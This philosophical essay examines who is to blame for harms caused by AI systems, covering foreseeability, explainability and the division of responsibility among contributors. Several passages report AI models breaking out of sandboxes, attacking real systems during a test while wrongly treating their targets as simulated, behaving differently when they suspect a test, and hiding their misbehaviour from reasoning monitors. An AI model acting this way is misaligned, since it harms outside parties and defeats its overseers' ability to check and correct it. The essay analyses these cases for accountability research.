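Philosophers disagree about how specifically a person must foresee a harm to be blamed for it. Zimmerman and Vargas think the person must foresee the specific kind of event that occurred, so John would have to believe that Mary might break her arm. Fischer and Tognazzini, among others, think it is enough to foresee something more general, such as somebody getting hurt. The maker of the chatbot meets even the stricter standard if it has counted cases of dangerous dosing advice. If it has only counted "serious failures" without looking at what they were, the stricter standard might excuse it. This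 seems a good reason to prefer the more general standard, since a company should not be able to gain an excuse by keeping vaguer statistics.

Testing less does not help the maker's case either. If it runs *n* test conversations and sees no failures, then at the usual 95% confidence level it can rule out only failure rates above about 3/*n*, because (1 − 3/*n*)^*n* is roughly e⁻³, or 0.05. Ten thousand clean tests are therefore compatible with a rate of three in ten thousand, which would mean three thousand failures a day in a system that handles ten million conversations a day. To show that the rate was below one in a million, the maker would need about three million clean tests that resembled real conversations.

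Foreseeing the failures does not make the maker blameworthy if it was right to release the system anyway, as the designers of the cancer program in the remote district were. But this is a justification rather than an excuse, and the maker would have to show that it warned users, that it could not have prevented more of the failures at a reasonable cost, and that the service does enough good. If a cheap filter would have caught eight of the ten failures, the maker is to blame for not using it, even though it could not have known which patients the filter would have protected.

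Suppose a chatbot sometimes swaps the doses of two medicines when patients paste in hospital letters written in two languages, and nobody had tested for this. If a tester had suggested trying such letters and a manager refused to save a day, the maker's ignorance is culpable and easy to trace. If nobody at the company thought to test them, but other developers had reported trouble with mixed languages, the maker should have known. If no developer had any reason to suspect the problem, ignorance excuses the maker for the first swapped doses. That excuse no longer applies once hospitals begin to report the errors, and a maker that leaves those reports unread is culpable.

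The maker may still have an excuse at the start, even though it knew that there would be failures it had not thought of. Every motorist knows that driving may cause some harm, and this does not make them responsible for every accident they are involved in. What people foresee counts against them only if it is specific enough to suggest a precaution. Knowing that something untested will go wrong does suggest a few, such as releasing the system to a small number of users first, watching what happens, and being ready to withdraw it. A maker that gave the chatbot to every hospital on the first day could be to blame for how many patients the flaw hurt, even if it was blameless for the flaw itself.

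### What developers could know in late 2026

How much developers can foresee depends on the tests and records available to them. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report for the UK government's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues divide AI oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents afterwards.

Before deployment, developers can measure how often a model misbehaves in situations they have thought of. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep them away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The chatbot's maker likewise knew the rate of a type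 of failure but did not have an explanation of each instance.

Such figures predict real behaviour only if the model acts the same way when nobody is testing it. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The company also looked for such suspicion in the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, the company found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figures for three other recent models were between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Without one, nobody can tell how far to correct the test results. For example, if a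 chatbot failed ten times as often in use as in tests, a maker who relied on the tests might expect ten failures a day when there would be a hundred.

Developers also make broader judgements about failures they have not found. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment (a tendency to act against their developers' intentions) that nobody had noticed. It based this judgement on experience with earlier models, knowledge of the training and tests of the models themselves. Anthropic also listed several ways it could be wrong. Models might have stronger hidden abilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. Some forms of misalignment might also appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find and more harmful than expected.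 After publishing this list, Anthropic could not plausibly say that it had never considered such failures, although the list is too general to predict any particular accident.

Monitoring a model in use can reveal failures that the tests missed, but UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated. Mills (2026) writes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting both safer and harder to monitor. If so, a developer could have fewer failures to answer for but be less likely to notice those that remain.

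Investigators can often establish what happened in an incident without fully explaining why. In a July 2026 exercise, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

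Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its stated reasons were therefore a poor guide to why it acted. The investigators did learn when the behaviour tends to recur, and found similar results in models from other companies. Developers who have read these findings can no longer treat this kind of failure as a surprise.

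Some ignorance has nothing to do with the complexity of neural networks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The fourth happened in January but was discovered only in August, when staff were assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The evidence of the January incident was already in the company's records, and finding it did not require understanding how a neural network works internally. If a similar failure had harmed someone in the meantime,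 ignorance would have been a weak excuse unless the company had no reason to look sooner.

### Whether releasing the system is the fault

If developers know that they do not fully understand their systems, we may not need to trace their responsibility back to an earlier fault. Releasing the system could itself be the fault. Matt King has argued that when a person lacks control at the time of the harm, their earlier recklessness or negligence can explain their responsibility. In *Tracing the Epistemic Condition*, he considers whether this also works for culpable ignorance. Flummer's *In Defense of Tracing* argues that tracing is still needed.

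If two companies take the same unreasonable risk and only one company's model hurts anybody, both companies were equally reckless. A defender of tracing can add that one of them is also responsible for an injury. But recklessness is enough to establish fault, and relying on it avoids much of Vargas's difficulty because the company only has to know about the risk when it takes it.

Whether the risk is unreasonable depends on more than how well the developer understands the system. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century with little idea of how they worked, but they were not at fault, because they had seen the effects in a great many patients and could watch each new patient closely. Still, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that advances in what AI can do must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. This is attractive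 as a general policy, since scrutiny is how people find out about failures before they become disasters.

Developers of AI have less evidence to rely on than anaesthetists do. They replace their models every few months, so experience with one model is only partial evidence about the next. People use the models for tasks that testers did not imagine, and a model, unlike an anaesthetic, may behave differently when it is being tested. When a system has a short track record and tests may mislead, understanding how it works would be especially valuable, and not having that understanding is a reason to release less, more slowly, or not at all.

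Someone who releases a system they do not understand is therefore at fault if the evidence of its safety is too weak for what the system will be able to do. A developer might reasonably let people draft letters using a model that shows signs of detecting tests, while tracking its mistakes. But relying only on test scores to let the same model change prescriptions without a pharmacist's approval would be reckless, even if no patient were harmed.

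## Whether accountability needs explainable systems

Companies, governments and campaign groups widely agree that AI should be explainable, meaning that people can get true and usable reasons for particular outputs. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, found versions of this principle at Microsoft, Google and the Future of Life Institute, among others. The principle appeals partly because, if nobody can say why a system treated someone badly, it is hard to see how anybody could answer for it.

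Suppose Nadia applies to a bank for a loan to open a bakery. The bank runs her application through a neural network it bought from a software company. The network gives her a low score. A loan officer called Peter turns her down, and she asks why.

### What needs explaining

Her question could be about any of four things:

- the output, or why the network gave this application a low score;
- the model's general behaviour, such as how often it is wrong and whether it gives some groups lower scores;
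- the decision to deploy it, or why the bank thought this network good enough for judging loans;
- the course of an accident, if Nadia should have got the loan and something went wrong along the way.

Opacity mainly makes the network's output hard to explain. It also makes the network's general behaviour harder to understand, though the bank can still measure much of it. But managers don't need to understand any of the scores to explain why they bought the network, and an investigator doesn't need to look at its weights to discover that a clerk entered Nadia's debts twice.

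People who disagree about explainability often have different items on this list in mind. One of the Future of Life Institute's principles requires that people be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. A bank with an opaque network can meet this requirement if the clerk's mistake caused the refusal, but it may not be able to if the network gave Nadia a low score because of her postcode.

### Why responsibility might require explanations

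Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, are concerned with blameworthiness. They want a person to make the final decision in most serious cases, because a fully automated decision may leave only people who could not have foreseen the particular harm. But putting a person in charge is not enough, they argue:

1. People are directly responsible for a decision only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, under the descriptions that matter morally.
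2. Someone who follows an opaque system's advice may know that they are rejecting an applicant without being in a position to know that they are discriminating against her.
3. An explanation of the advice would often put them in a position to know this.
4. So the person who decides often needs an explanation in order to be responsible for the decision.

In their example, Herbert, a personnel manager, rejects April, a Black woman, on the advice of an accredited hiring system. The system is biased, but Herbert has good reason to think it is not, so he is not to blame for discriminating against her. With an explanation, he might have learned that the system relied on April's university, hobbies and postcode. He could then have noticed that the university was historically Black and suspected bias.

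Baum and colleagues also consider what happens when Herbert disagrees with the system. He puts April among the top three candidates and the system does not. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so whatever he decides is arbitrary. Baum and colleagues conclude that unexplained advice is pointless when he agrees with it and undermines his responsibility when he disagrees.

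This goes too far, because agreement is also informative. Suppose Herbert and the system each judge correctly whether a candidate is suitable 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 64 cases out of 68, or 94%. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so Herbert might as well toss a coin, as Baum and colleagues fear. But if the system is right 90% of the time and Herbert only 70%, then only the system is right in 27% of cases and only Herbert in 7%, so the system is right in 27 disagreements out of 34, or 79%. He then has a good reason to defer to it even if he doesn't know how it reached its result.

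Baum and colleagues accept that a track record can help in this way, but they point out that it is hard to establish one in tasks like hiring. A company seldom learns how well the people it rejected would have done. Herbert also could not tell from a good track record whether he was discriminating against April, so their argument is strongest for wrongs that depend on the reasons for a decision.

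Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, bases his argument on answerability to the people affected rather than on blame. They may rightly demand reasons for what others do to them, and in his view only human beings can give reasons. If Peter relies on a score that he cannot explain, he has no reasons to give Nadia, and he fails her even if the score was correct.

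Coeckelbergh concludes that an AI system only has to be transparent enough for people to explain their decisions to other people. He does not require machines to explain themselves, or a complete account of what went on inside them. He also thinks we should not demand more of people who use AI than of anyone else, and he suggests asking those affected what they want to know.

Explanations may also help people to contest and correct decisions. Buijsman (2026) reports in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy. People need to know the rules so they can plan their lives, and what went wrong so they can put it right. An applicant who knows why a bank refused her can pay off a debt, or argue that the bank misjudged her.

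Developers also need to correct mistakes. Sometimes they can guess the cause from the output alone, as when Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. Subtler errors are harder to diagnose. But Buijsman admits that expecting explanations to lead to precise repairs may be partly wishful thinking, since developers can do little to a network except train it further. Researchers can now change some of a network's internal parts directly, but the changes don't always have the intended effects.

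### Why it might not

Robbins thinks the usual principle misplaces the duty to explain, which comes from the harm an act can do. A parent may reasonably demand that a girl explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly began to dance. It would therefore be a mistake to require children, or AI systems, to be explainable in general. A bank may use an opaque network to flag suspicious card payments, because the customer can simply confirm a genuine payment. Refusing a loan needs an explanation whether a person or a machine decides, so Robbins concludes that banks should not leave loan decisions to opaque machine learning.

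He also sees a problem with asking for explainable machine learning instead. An explanation helps Peter only if he can tell which considerations are acceptable. But if the bank already knows which ones are, it can write them into an ordinary program and doesn't need a neural network. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, reply that people may agree on the considerations without knowing how much weight each should have. A law school might consider only college grades and an admission test, and use machine learning to find the best combination. Peter can also recognise a bad reason, such as Nadia's height, without having a complete list of good ones.

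Robbins's way of sorting decisions is less convincing for medicine. He thinks that a system for detecting cancerous moles need not be explainable, because a positive result merely leads to a biopsy. But a patient whose cancer the system misses may go home untreated. Robbins mentions that one such system performed poorly on dark skin, and he regards this as a performance problem. That is fair, because a hospital can discover it by testing the system on more patients, but the patient with the missed cancer may still want to know why her doctor relied on the result.

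The philosopher Alex London, whose views Buijsman summarises, compares opaque AI with treatments that doctors use without knowing how they work, as they long did with anaesthetics. Babic and colleagues give the example of paracetamol. *The Allure of Simplicity* describes this as a consistency argument that medical AI should have to meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. If a less accurate but more explainable system misses more cancers, London thinks that choosing it for its explanations harms patients.

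A doctor who prescribes paracetamol without fully knowing how it works can still give the patient a reason, because she is in pain and the drug relieves pain. When Peter tells Nadia that the network's predictions are usually right, he gives her a reason to trust the network but says nothing about her. She might accept this from a doctor who is trying to help her and whose advice she can refuse, but it is a poorer answer from a bank that is turning her away.

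An accurate prediction can also mislead. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated those with asthma as lower risk. They did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who needed intensive care would have endangered patients with asthma.

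Buijsman adds that an accurate system does not guarantee that the people using it will make good decisions. In an experiment by Max Schemmer and colleagues, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. They got 53.9% right, compared with 55.5% for people working without it, because they kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where the system disagreed with them. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem among 181 professional recruiters. Recruiters given a system with 85% accuracy put in less effort and did worse than those given one with 75% accuracy.

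Several studies found that telling people which features influenced a system's output improved their decisions little or not at all. Buijsman suspects that these explanations gave people no real understanding, since the people who received them were no better at predicting what the system would do next. In a few studies, explanations designed to make outputs easier to check reduced over-reliance. So a bank that wants better decisions has to test whether its explanations improve them.

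Babic and colleagues argue that people are owed a justification, which need not be an explanation. They distinguish motivating reasons, which actually move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An American appeal judge generally asks whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and does not try to find out what actually motivated the trial judge. In the same way, a hospital could justify a patient's place in the queue for a kidney by showing that it reflects need and the chance of success, even if nobody can trace how an algorithm calculated it. Explanations are not sufficient either. If a perfectly transparent algorithm moved patients down the queue for driving red sports cars, understanding it would make people trust it less.

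The distinction is useful, but motivating reasons still matter when they are improper. Suppose the bank points to Nadia's debts, which would have been a good reason to refuse her, but the network gave her a low score because of her ethnicity. Applicants with the same debts and a different ethnicity got loans. The bank has justified refusing someone with her debts, but not treating her differently from those applicants. Babic and colleagues allow for something similar when they say it would matter if a trial judge had taken a bribe. Comparing outcomes across many applicants could reveal a general bias, but would not settle whether it affected Nadia.

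*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) warns that explanations may direct blame at the wrong party. A system that appears to give reasons may look like an agent who deserves blame, which draws attention away from its developers. If the bank tells Nadia that she would have got the loan with more savings, the refusal may seem her own fault, although she has no control over the network. Peter may also absorb blame that belongs to the software company. Lima and colleagues infer these effects from research on related questions and did not test them directly. They do not oppose all explanations, but they prefer models that are simple enough to understand from the start over explanations that a tool generates afterwards.

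### What the bank can tell Nadia

Suppose the bank keeps good records but nobody can explain the score. The bank can still tell Nadia what data it used, so she can point out that she paid off one of the debts last year. It can tell her who chose the network, what tests the network passed, and whether Peter had the power to overrule it. It can also compare the scores of different groups of applicants, although Baum and colleagues note that developers often lack the data to do this. Even with that data, the bank would know how many of its borrowers failed to repay, but not how many of the people it refused would have repaid.

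The bank can even learn something about the score by changing one entry in Nadia's application and running the network again. If a different postcode lifts her above the cut-off, her postcode made a difference, and the bank can discover this without understanding the weights. But the number of possible tests grows quickly when the bank changes several entries at once. An application with 40 yes-or-no entries allows 40 ways to change one of them, 780 ways to change two and about 3.8 million ways to change six. A long list of changes that would have reversed the result might not amount to a reason either. It might show that Nadia would have got the loan if she had been older, lived in another street or opened a second bank account.

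The bank cannot tell Nadia whether the grounds for the low score were any good. Suppose she has a gap in her work history because she spent two years caring for her mother. If Peter had refused her because of the gap, she could have argued that it was no sign of how she would run a bakery. She cannot dispute the score in this way, because nobody can state the reasoning behind it. As Buijsman points out, people can accept all the facts behind a decision and still dispute the reasoning, and data and performance figures do not help them do so.

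Buijsman sees this as a reason to change the system's role. He describes a health insurer whose AI automatically pays claims with high scores and sends the rest to an employee, who judges them without AI assistance. If the bank did the same, every refusal would come from someone who had read the application and could give reasons. Similarly, an AI system can suggest tests for a patient with possible sepsis and leave the doctor to diagnose the patient from the results. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined the images independently, and a patient had further tests if either found something suspicious.

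These arrangements let people explain the final decision while the AI remains opaque, but they do not remove every complaint. Suppose the network approves one applicant but sends the application of Nadia, whose finances are the same, to Peter, who refuses it. His reasons do not explain why the other applicant never had to satisfy him. Peter may also guess that the applications on his desk are the ones with low scores. Still, the arrangements are a large improvement on asking him to approve scores that he cannot assess. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate in medicine, similarly finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

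### Explanations that are plausible but false

The bank might instead buy a tool that explains every score, but the explanations could be wrong. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how a model reached its decision, and plausible if it merely sounds reasonable to people.

One popular tool, LIME, approximates the network with a simpler model that gives similar results for applications like Nadia's. The simpler model adds up a few factors, each multiplied by a fixed number, and LIME presents those numbers as the explanation. Babic and colleagues object that this is a rationalisation, because the simpler model can closely match the network for applications like hers but not for all applications.

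Suppose the network's score is ten times the square root of an applicant's income in thousands, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 70. Nadia earns 25,000 and scores 50. Near that income, each extra thousand adds about one point, so the simpler model implies that she needs to earn 45,000. If she reaches that income, the network will give her a score of about 67 and the bank will refuse her again, because she needs 49,000. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximations can still help clinicians to understand a system and to justify decisions that draw on it. They may, but someone has to check how far an approximation holds before a person relies on it. Here the bank could have done so by running the network again with an income of 45,000.

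Language models raise the problem in a different form because they can write out reasons in fluent prose. Many produce a "chain of thought", which is step-by-step reasoning written before the answer. To test whether this reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, researchers put a hint about the answer in the question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that models frequently follow the hint without mentioning it. Researchers have also cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the answer often stays the same, so it cannot have depended on the written steps.

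The results vary with the task and the model. Reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* notes, but some models keep producing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that answers depend more on the written steps in harder problems and in models trained specifically to reason. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without such training, though the comparison used only one kind of hint. The paper also describes models whose reasoning seems faithful but leaves out key factors. This would be a serious problem in Nadia's case, because an explanation could mention her debts accurately but leave out her postcode.

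Better models will not necessarily solve the problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that training usually rewards a model for a correct answer, not for accurately describing how it got there. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) warns that explanations may therefore become more convincing without becoming more faithful. Training against bad reasoning can even make explanations less faithful. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes an experiment in which a second model monitored the reasoning of agents exploiting flaws in their training goals. When trained too hard against bad reasoning, the agents continued to misbehave but learned to keep it out of their written reasoning.

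A false explanation can undermine responsibility more than no explanation. Without one, Peter at least knows that he does not understand the score. A convincing but false paragraph about Nadia's debts gives him less reason to suspect discrimination and a better excuse for missing it. Nadia may spend two years paying off debts that made no difference to the score. The blame shifts from Peter to whoever supplied the explanations without testing them, or bought them without asking whether they had been tested.

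*It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes one such test, which changes the factors given as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. The bank could take a thousand refusals that the model attributed to debt, remove the debt from each application and run them again. If 400 of the applicants are still refused, debt was not decisive for them. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that current tests may not suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because the same question can produce different answers and explanations each time. The bank would therefore have to run each application several times, but it would learn whether to show Nadia these explanations at all.

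### Records, and who holds them

Traceability provides records of who decided what, when and on what information, rather than an explanation of the output. Coeckelbergh compares this with air accident investigations, which reconstruct who did what and when. Investigators also examine the many things involved, since a faulty sensor may have given wrong data to software that was working as intended.

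Lima and colleagues recommend a framework by Jennifer Cobbe and others that calls for records at every stage. The records cover the decision to commission a system and its purpose, the data and tests its developers used, how people operated it, and any later investigations. Suppose they show that a manager at Nadia's bank raised the cut-off from 60 to 70 to reduce the month's lending, and that nobody checked the effect on small businesses. If Nadia scored 65, the manager's decision explains the refusal, and the bank can reconsider it without knowing why she scored 65. If she scored 30, the records will help less, because she would have been refused under the old cut-off too.

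European law gives people in Nadia's position some right to an explanation, although lawyers have disputed how much. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Robbins notes that many people find a right to explanation in its Recital 71, while Sandra Wachter and colleagues argued in 2016 that no such right follows. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about automated credit assessment, that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. The EU's AI Act also provides for explanations of the part that certain high-risk systems played in a decision, including when a person made the decision based on the system's output.

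A right to an explanation is of little use if the organisation that owes it lacks the facts. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, argue that this often happens in the EU. The bank, the software company, the cloud provider and the model's developer may each hold part of the evidence. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the version of the model, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds that turned its output into a result. Suppliers also update their models, so a system the bank tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. Without records of the changes, it may be impossible to tell which version produced Nadia's refusal.

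The bank can fix this without a breakthrough in understanding neural networks. It can require the records in its contract with the software company, and refuse to use the network for loans if the company will not supply them. If it signs without them, it has chosen to be unable to answer, and Nadia bears the consequences unless the law presumes a fault when such evidence is missing.

### What each kind of responsibility needs

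*Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies* (Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2022) separates causal explanations from normative ones. "The insulin lowered the patient's glucose" is a causal explanation, whereas a normative explanation justifies prescribing the insulin. Explainability techniques can help people describe a model and roughly how it works, but people have to supply the normative reasons themselves.

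To be answerable, people must be able to give normative reasons for the decisions they made. The bank's managers can give Nadia their reasons for using the network whether or not anyone understands its outputs. But if the score determined the decision, a full answer must also explain the score. So where a refusal does serious harm, the bank should either obtain explanations that it has tested or let a person decide on grounds they can state.

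Blame depends on what people knew and did. A manager who ignored evidence that the network was unreliable can be blamed without an explanation of Nadia's score. But blaming Peter for discriminating against her usually requires showing that he knew, or should have known, what the score depended on. He could have learned this from an explanation, a warning from a colleague or a pattern in earlier refusals.

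Accountability to a regulator needs records and test results. A regulator doesn't need to know why a network performs badly to forbid a bank from using it. Explanations would help the regulator judge individual complaints, but only if it could check that they accurately described how the network reached its decisions.

Legal liability requires the least explanation of a system when the law does not require fault. Porter and colleagues explain that it is then enough for the defendant to have had the right connection to the harm. Where the law does require fault, Nadia must normally show that somebody was careless and that the carelessness caused her to lose the loan. Running the application again with the correct data may prove this causal link, even if the network remains opaque.

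Forward-looking responsibility gives the bank a reason to seek explanations even when nobody is to blame, because a mistake is easier to prevent when its cause is known. If the bank cannot find the cause, it can still send the doubtful applications to Peter or stop using the network.

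## How much each of many contributors is responsible

Even when good records show exactly what everyone did, it may be unclear how responsible each person is. Suppose Ana and ten colleagues at an AI company all vote to release a medical chatbot, which then harms a patient. Ana might be one-eleventh responsible, wholly responsible, or something in between.

### Whether responsibility is a fixed sum

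People often talk as if every outcome came with a fixed amount of responsibility to be divided among those who brought it about. This view works for compensation. If the patient lost 110,000 euros, the payments should add up to 110,000 euros, so each of the eleven contributors pays less because the others pay too.

Blame is harder to divide into shares. Indiana University's philosophy department illustrates the difficulty with Shirley Jackson's story "The Lottery", in which about 300 villagers stone one of their neighbours to death. If they share the blame equally, each bears 1/300 of it, and nobody seems to be responsible for a murder. By that reasoning, anyone planning a murder could escape nearly all the guilt by recruiting enough helpers.

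The philosopher Michael Zimmerman thought that two people can each be fully responsible for the same outcome. He rejected the idea that contributors divide a fixed amount of responsibility among themselves, and Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, quotes his remark that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". Zimmerman reasoned that a second wrongdoer does not give the first an excuse or a justification. If two testers ignore the same warning, for example, neither makes it harder for the other to heed.

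What other people do can sometimes reduce a person's responsibility. For example, an engineer may reasonably rely on a colleague who has promised to check her work. But her excuse is that she had good reason to expect the check, and that would excuse her just as much if the colleague turned out to be blameless.

### Acts that suffice and acts that are only necessary

Zimmerman's view is most convincing when either person's act would have been enough to cause the outcome. Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when two or more actual events were each sufficient for it and none was necessary. In the usual example, two assassins' bullets hit a victim at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him.

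In Kiener's version, Carol is the lead engineer for a self-driving car's neural networks, and Dan operates the car. An anomaly in the car's data processing makes it accelerate unexpectedly. Settings that Dan chose also make it accelerate, and either one alone would have caused the crash.

Kiener concludes that Carol and Dan each fully caused the crash. The but-for test implies that neither contributed, because either her software fault or his settings alone would have crashed the car, but this must be wrong because their work plainly wrecked it. Kiener stipulates that both took proper care because he is asking whether people must answer for harm they caused without being at fault. If both had been careless, Thompson's objection to the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway would apply to each of them.

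Contributions jointly cause an outcome when each is necessary and none is sufficient. In another of Kiener's cases, Carol's software speeds a car up whenever the sensors detect a clear road, and it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for one. Dan has fitted the car with fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, the tyres lose their grip, and it crashes. Either different software or different tyres would have prevented the crash. Kiener thinks joint causation is the most common pattern in AI, where the partial contributions of developers and users add up.

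Sometimes a second fault has no effect on the outcome. Suppose Dan's settings make the car accelerate and crash, but a flaw in Carol's backup system would have caused the same crash if his settings had been safe. Dan, not Carol, caused the crash. If she was careless, she is to blame for building a flawed backup, but not for this crash.

### Whether responsibility is proportionate to causal contribution

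If Carol fully caused the first crash but only helped to cause the one in the fog, she may be less responsible for the second. In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, Bernstein raises this question using two pairs of assassins. One pair shoots an ordinary victim, whom either bullet alone would kill. The other pair shoots an unusually hardy victim, who dies only because both bullets hit him. The assassins work independently, and none of them knows how many bullets are needed to kill the victim.

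Bernstein holds that doing the same thing with the same intention does not make all four equally responsible, because how things turned out also matters. She defends a principle of proportionality, on which people are responsible for an outcome in proportion to how much they actually contributed to causing it. She argues that people are responsible only for what they cause, so someone who causes only part of an outcome is responsible only for that part.

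Kiener objects that Bernstein confuses causing part of an outcome with partly causing an outcome. Two people who paint a wall can each cause part of the result, but a death has no parts, so each assassin partly causes the whole death. On Bernstein's reasoning, each would be responsible only for a bullet wound, and nobody would be responsible for the death.

Kiener nevertheless keeps the principle and gives it a different basis. A person's responsibility depends on how they are related to the outcome, and fully causing something is a different relation from contributing to it. This allows for a difference in responsibility, but it doesn't show that the difference must be proportionate, or that the difference matters when the assassins made identical choices.

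Even if the principle is true, it does not determine which assassins are more responsible. On a productive theory, causing something means transferring energy to it. A bullet that kills unaided then contributes more to the death than one that needs help, so the ordinary victim's assassins are more responsible. On a counterfactual theory, an act is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it (the but-for test). The hardy victim would have lived if either assassin had not fired, whereas the ordinary victim would have died anyway, so the hardy victim's assassins are more responsible.

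Bernstein gives examples that favour the counterfactual theory. If five soldiers must all press their buttons to launch a weapon at children, one soldier who refuses saves the children single-handedly. If a hundred assassins each press a button that alone would have launched a fatal missile, many people feel that their number makes each less responsible. Bernstein does not choose between the theories. In *Causal and Moral Indeterminacy*, she argues that where causation is indeterminate, moral responsibility is too.

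She also doubts that any leading theory measures what matters morally. Suppose a scientist hoists a weapon onto a launch pad for a test, and a politician breaks into the controls and launches it. The scientist transferred far more energy, but the politician is more responsible. The simple counterfactual theory cannot distinguish their contributions, because the launch depended on both. The same problem would arise if an engineer spent two years training a model and an executive released it with a one-line email.

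The principle also makes responsibility depend on luck, as Bernstein acknowledges. Carol cannot influence which tyres Dan buys. If blame depends only on what people control, his choice should not affect how much she is to blame, whichever theory of causation is right.

### Measuring how close a person came to being decisive

A legal test counts Carol and Dan as causes of both crashes. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described it, and Richard Wright developed it as the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". On Halpern's interpretation in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), an act caused an outcome if it belongs to a set of events that actually happened, and that set was sufficient for the outcome with the act but not without it.

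Suppose the company releases a model if a simple majority of the eleven votes for it. Ana's vote and those of any five colleagues form a sufficient set, because six votes are a majority. Without hers, the other five are not enough. Her vote is therefore a cause of the release, and so is everyone else's, although the company would still have released the model if any one of them had voted against it.

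Halpern complains that the test leaves "sufficient" undefined. For example, the flaw in Carol's unused backup would have wrecked the car if Dan's settings had not, so one might call it sufficient and count Carol as a cause. To exclude her, we have to specify that the backup never switched on, so we already need to know how the crash happened. The test also gives the same answer whether the vote was 11–0 or 6–5.

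Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure that comes in degrees. They ask how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on a particular person's act. If the smallest number of changes is *k*, that person's degree of responsibility is

1/(1 + *k*).

Someone whose act did not cause the outcome has a degree of 0.

In an 11–0 vote, Ana could not have changed the result alone. But if five of her colleagues had voted no, the vote would have been 6–5 and hers would have been decisive. Five is the fewest changes that would make her vote decisive, so *k* is 5 and her degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote was 6–5 to begin with, each of the six in the majority was decisive, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1.

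| Vote | Changes needed (*k*) | Degree for each yes voter | Sum over all yes voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 1.83 |
| 9–2 | 3 | 1/4 | 2.25 |
| 7–4 | 1 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The last column shows that the formula does not divide up a fixed total. Like the counterfactual theory, it gives Carol and Dan 1/2 each for the overdetermined crash and 1 each for the crash in the fog.

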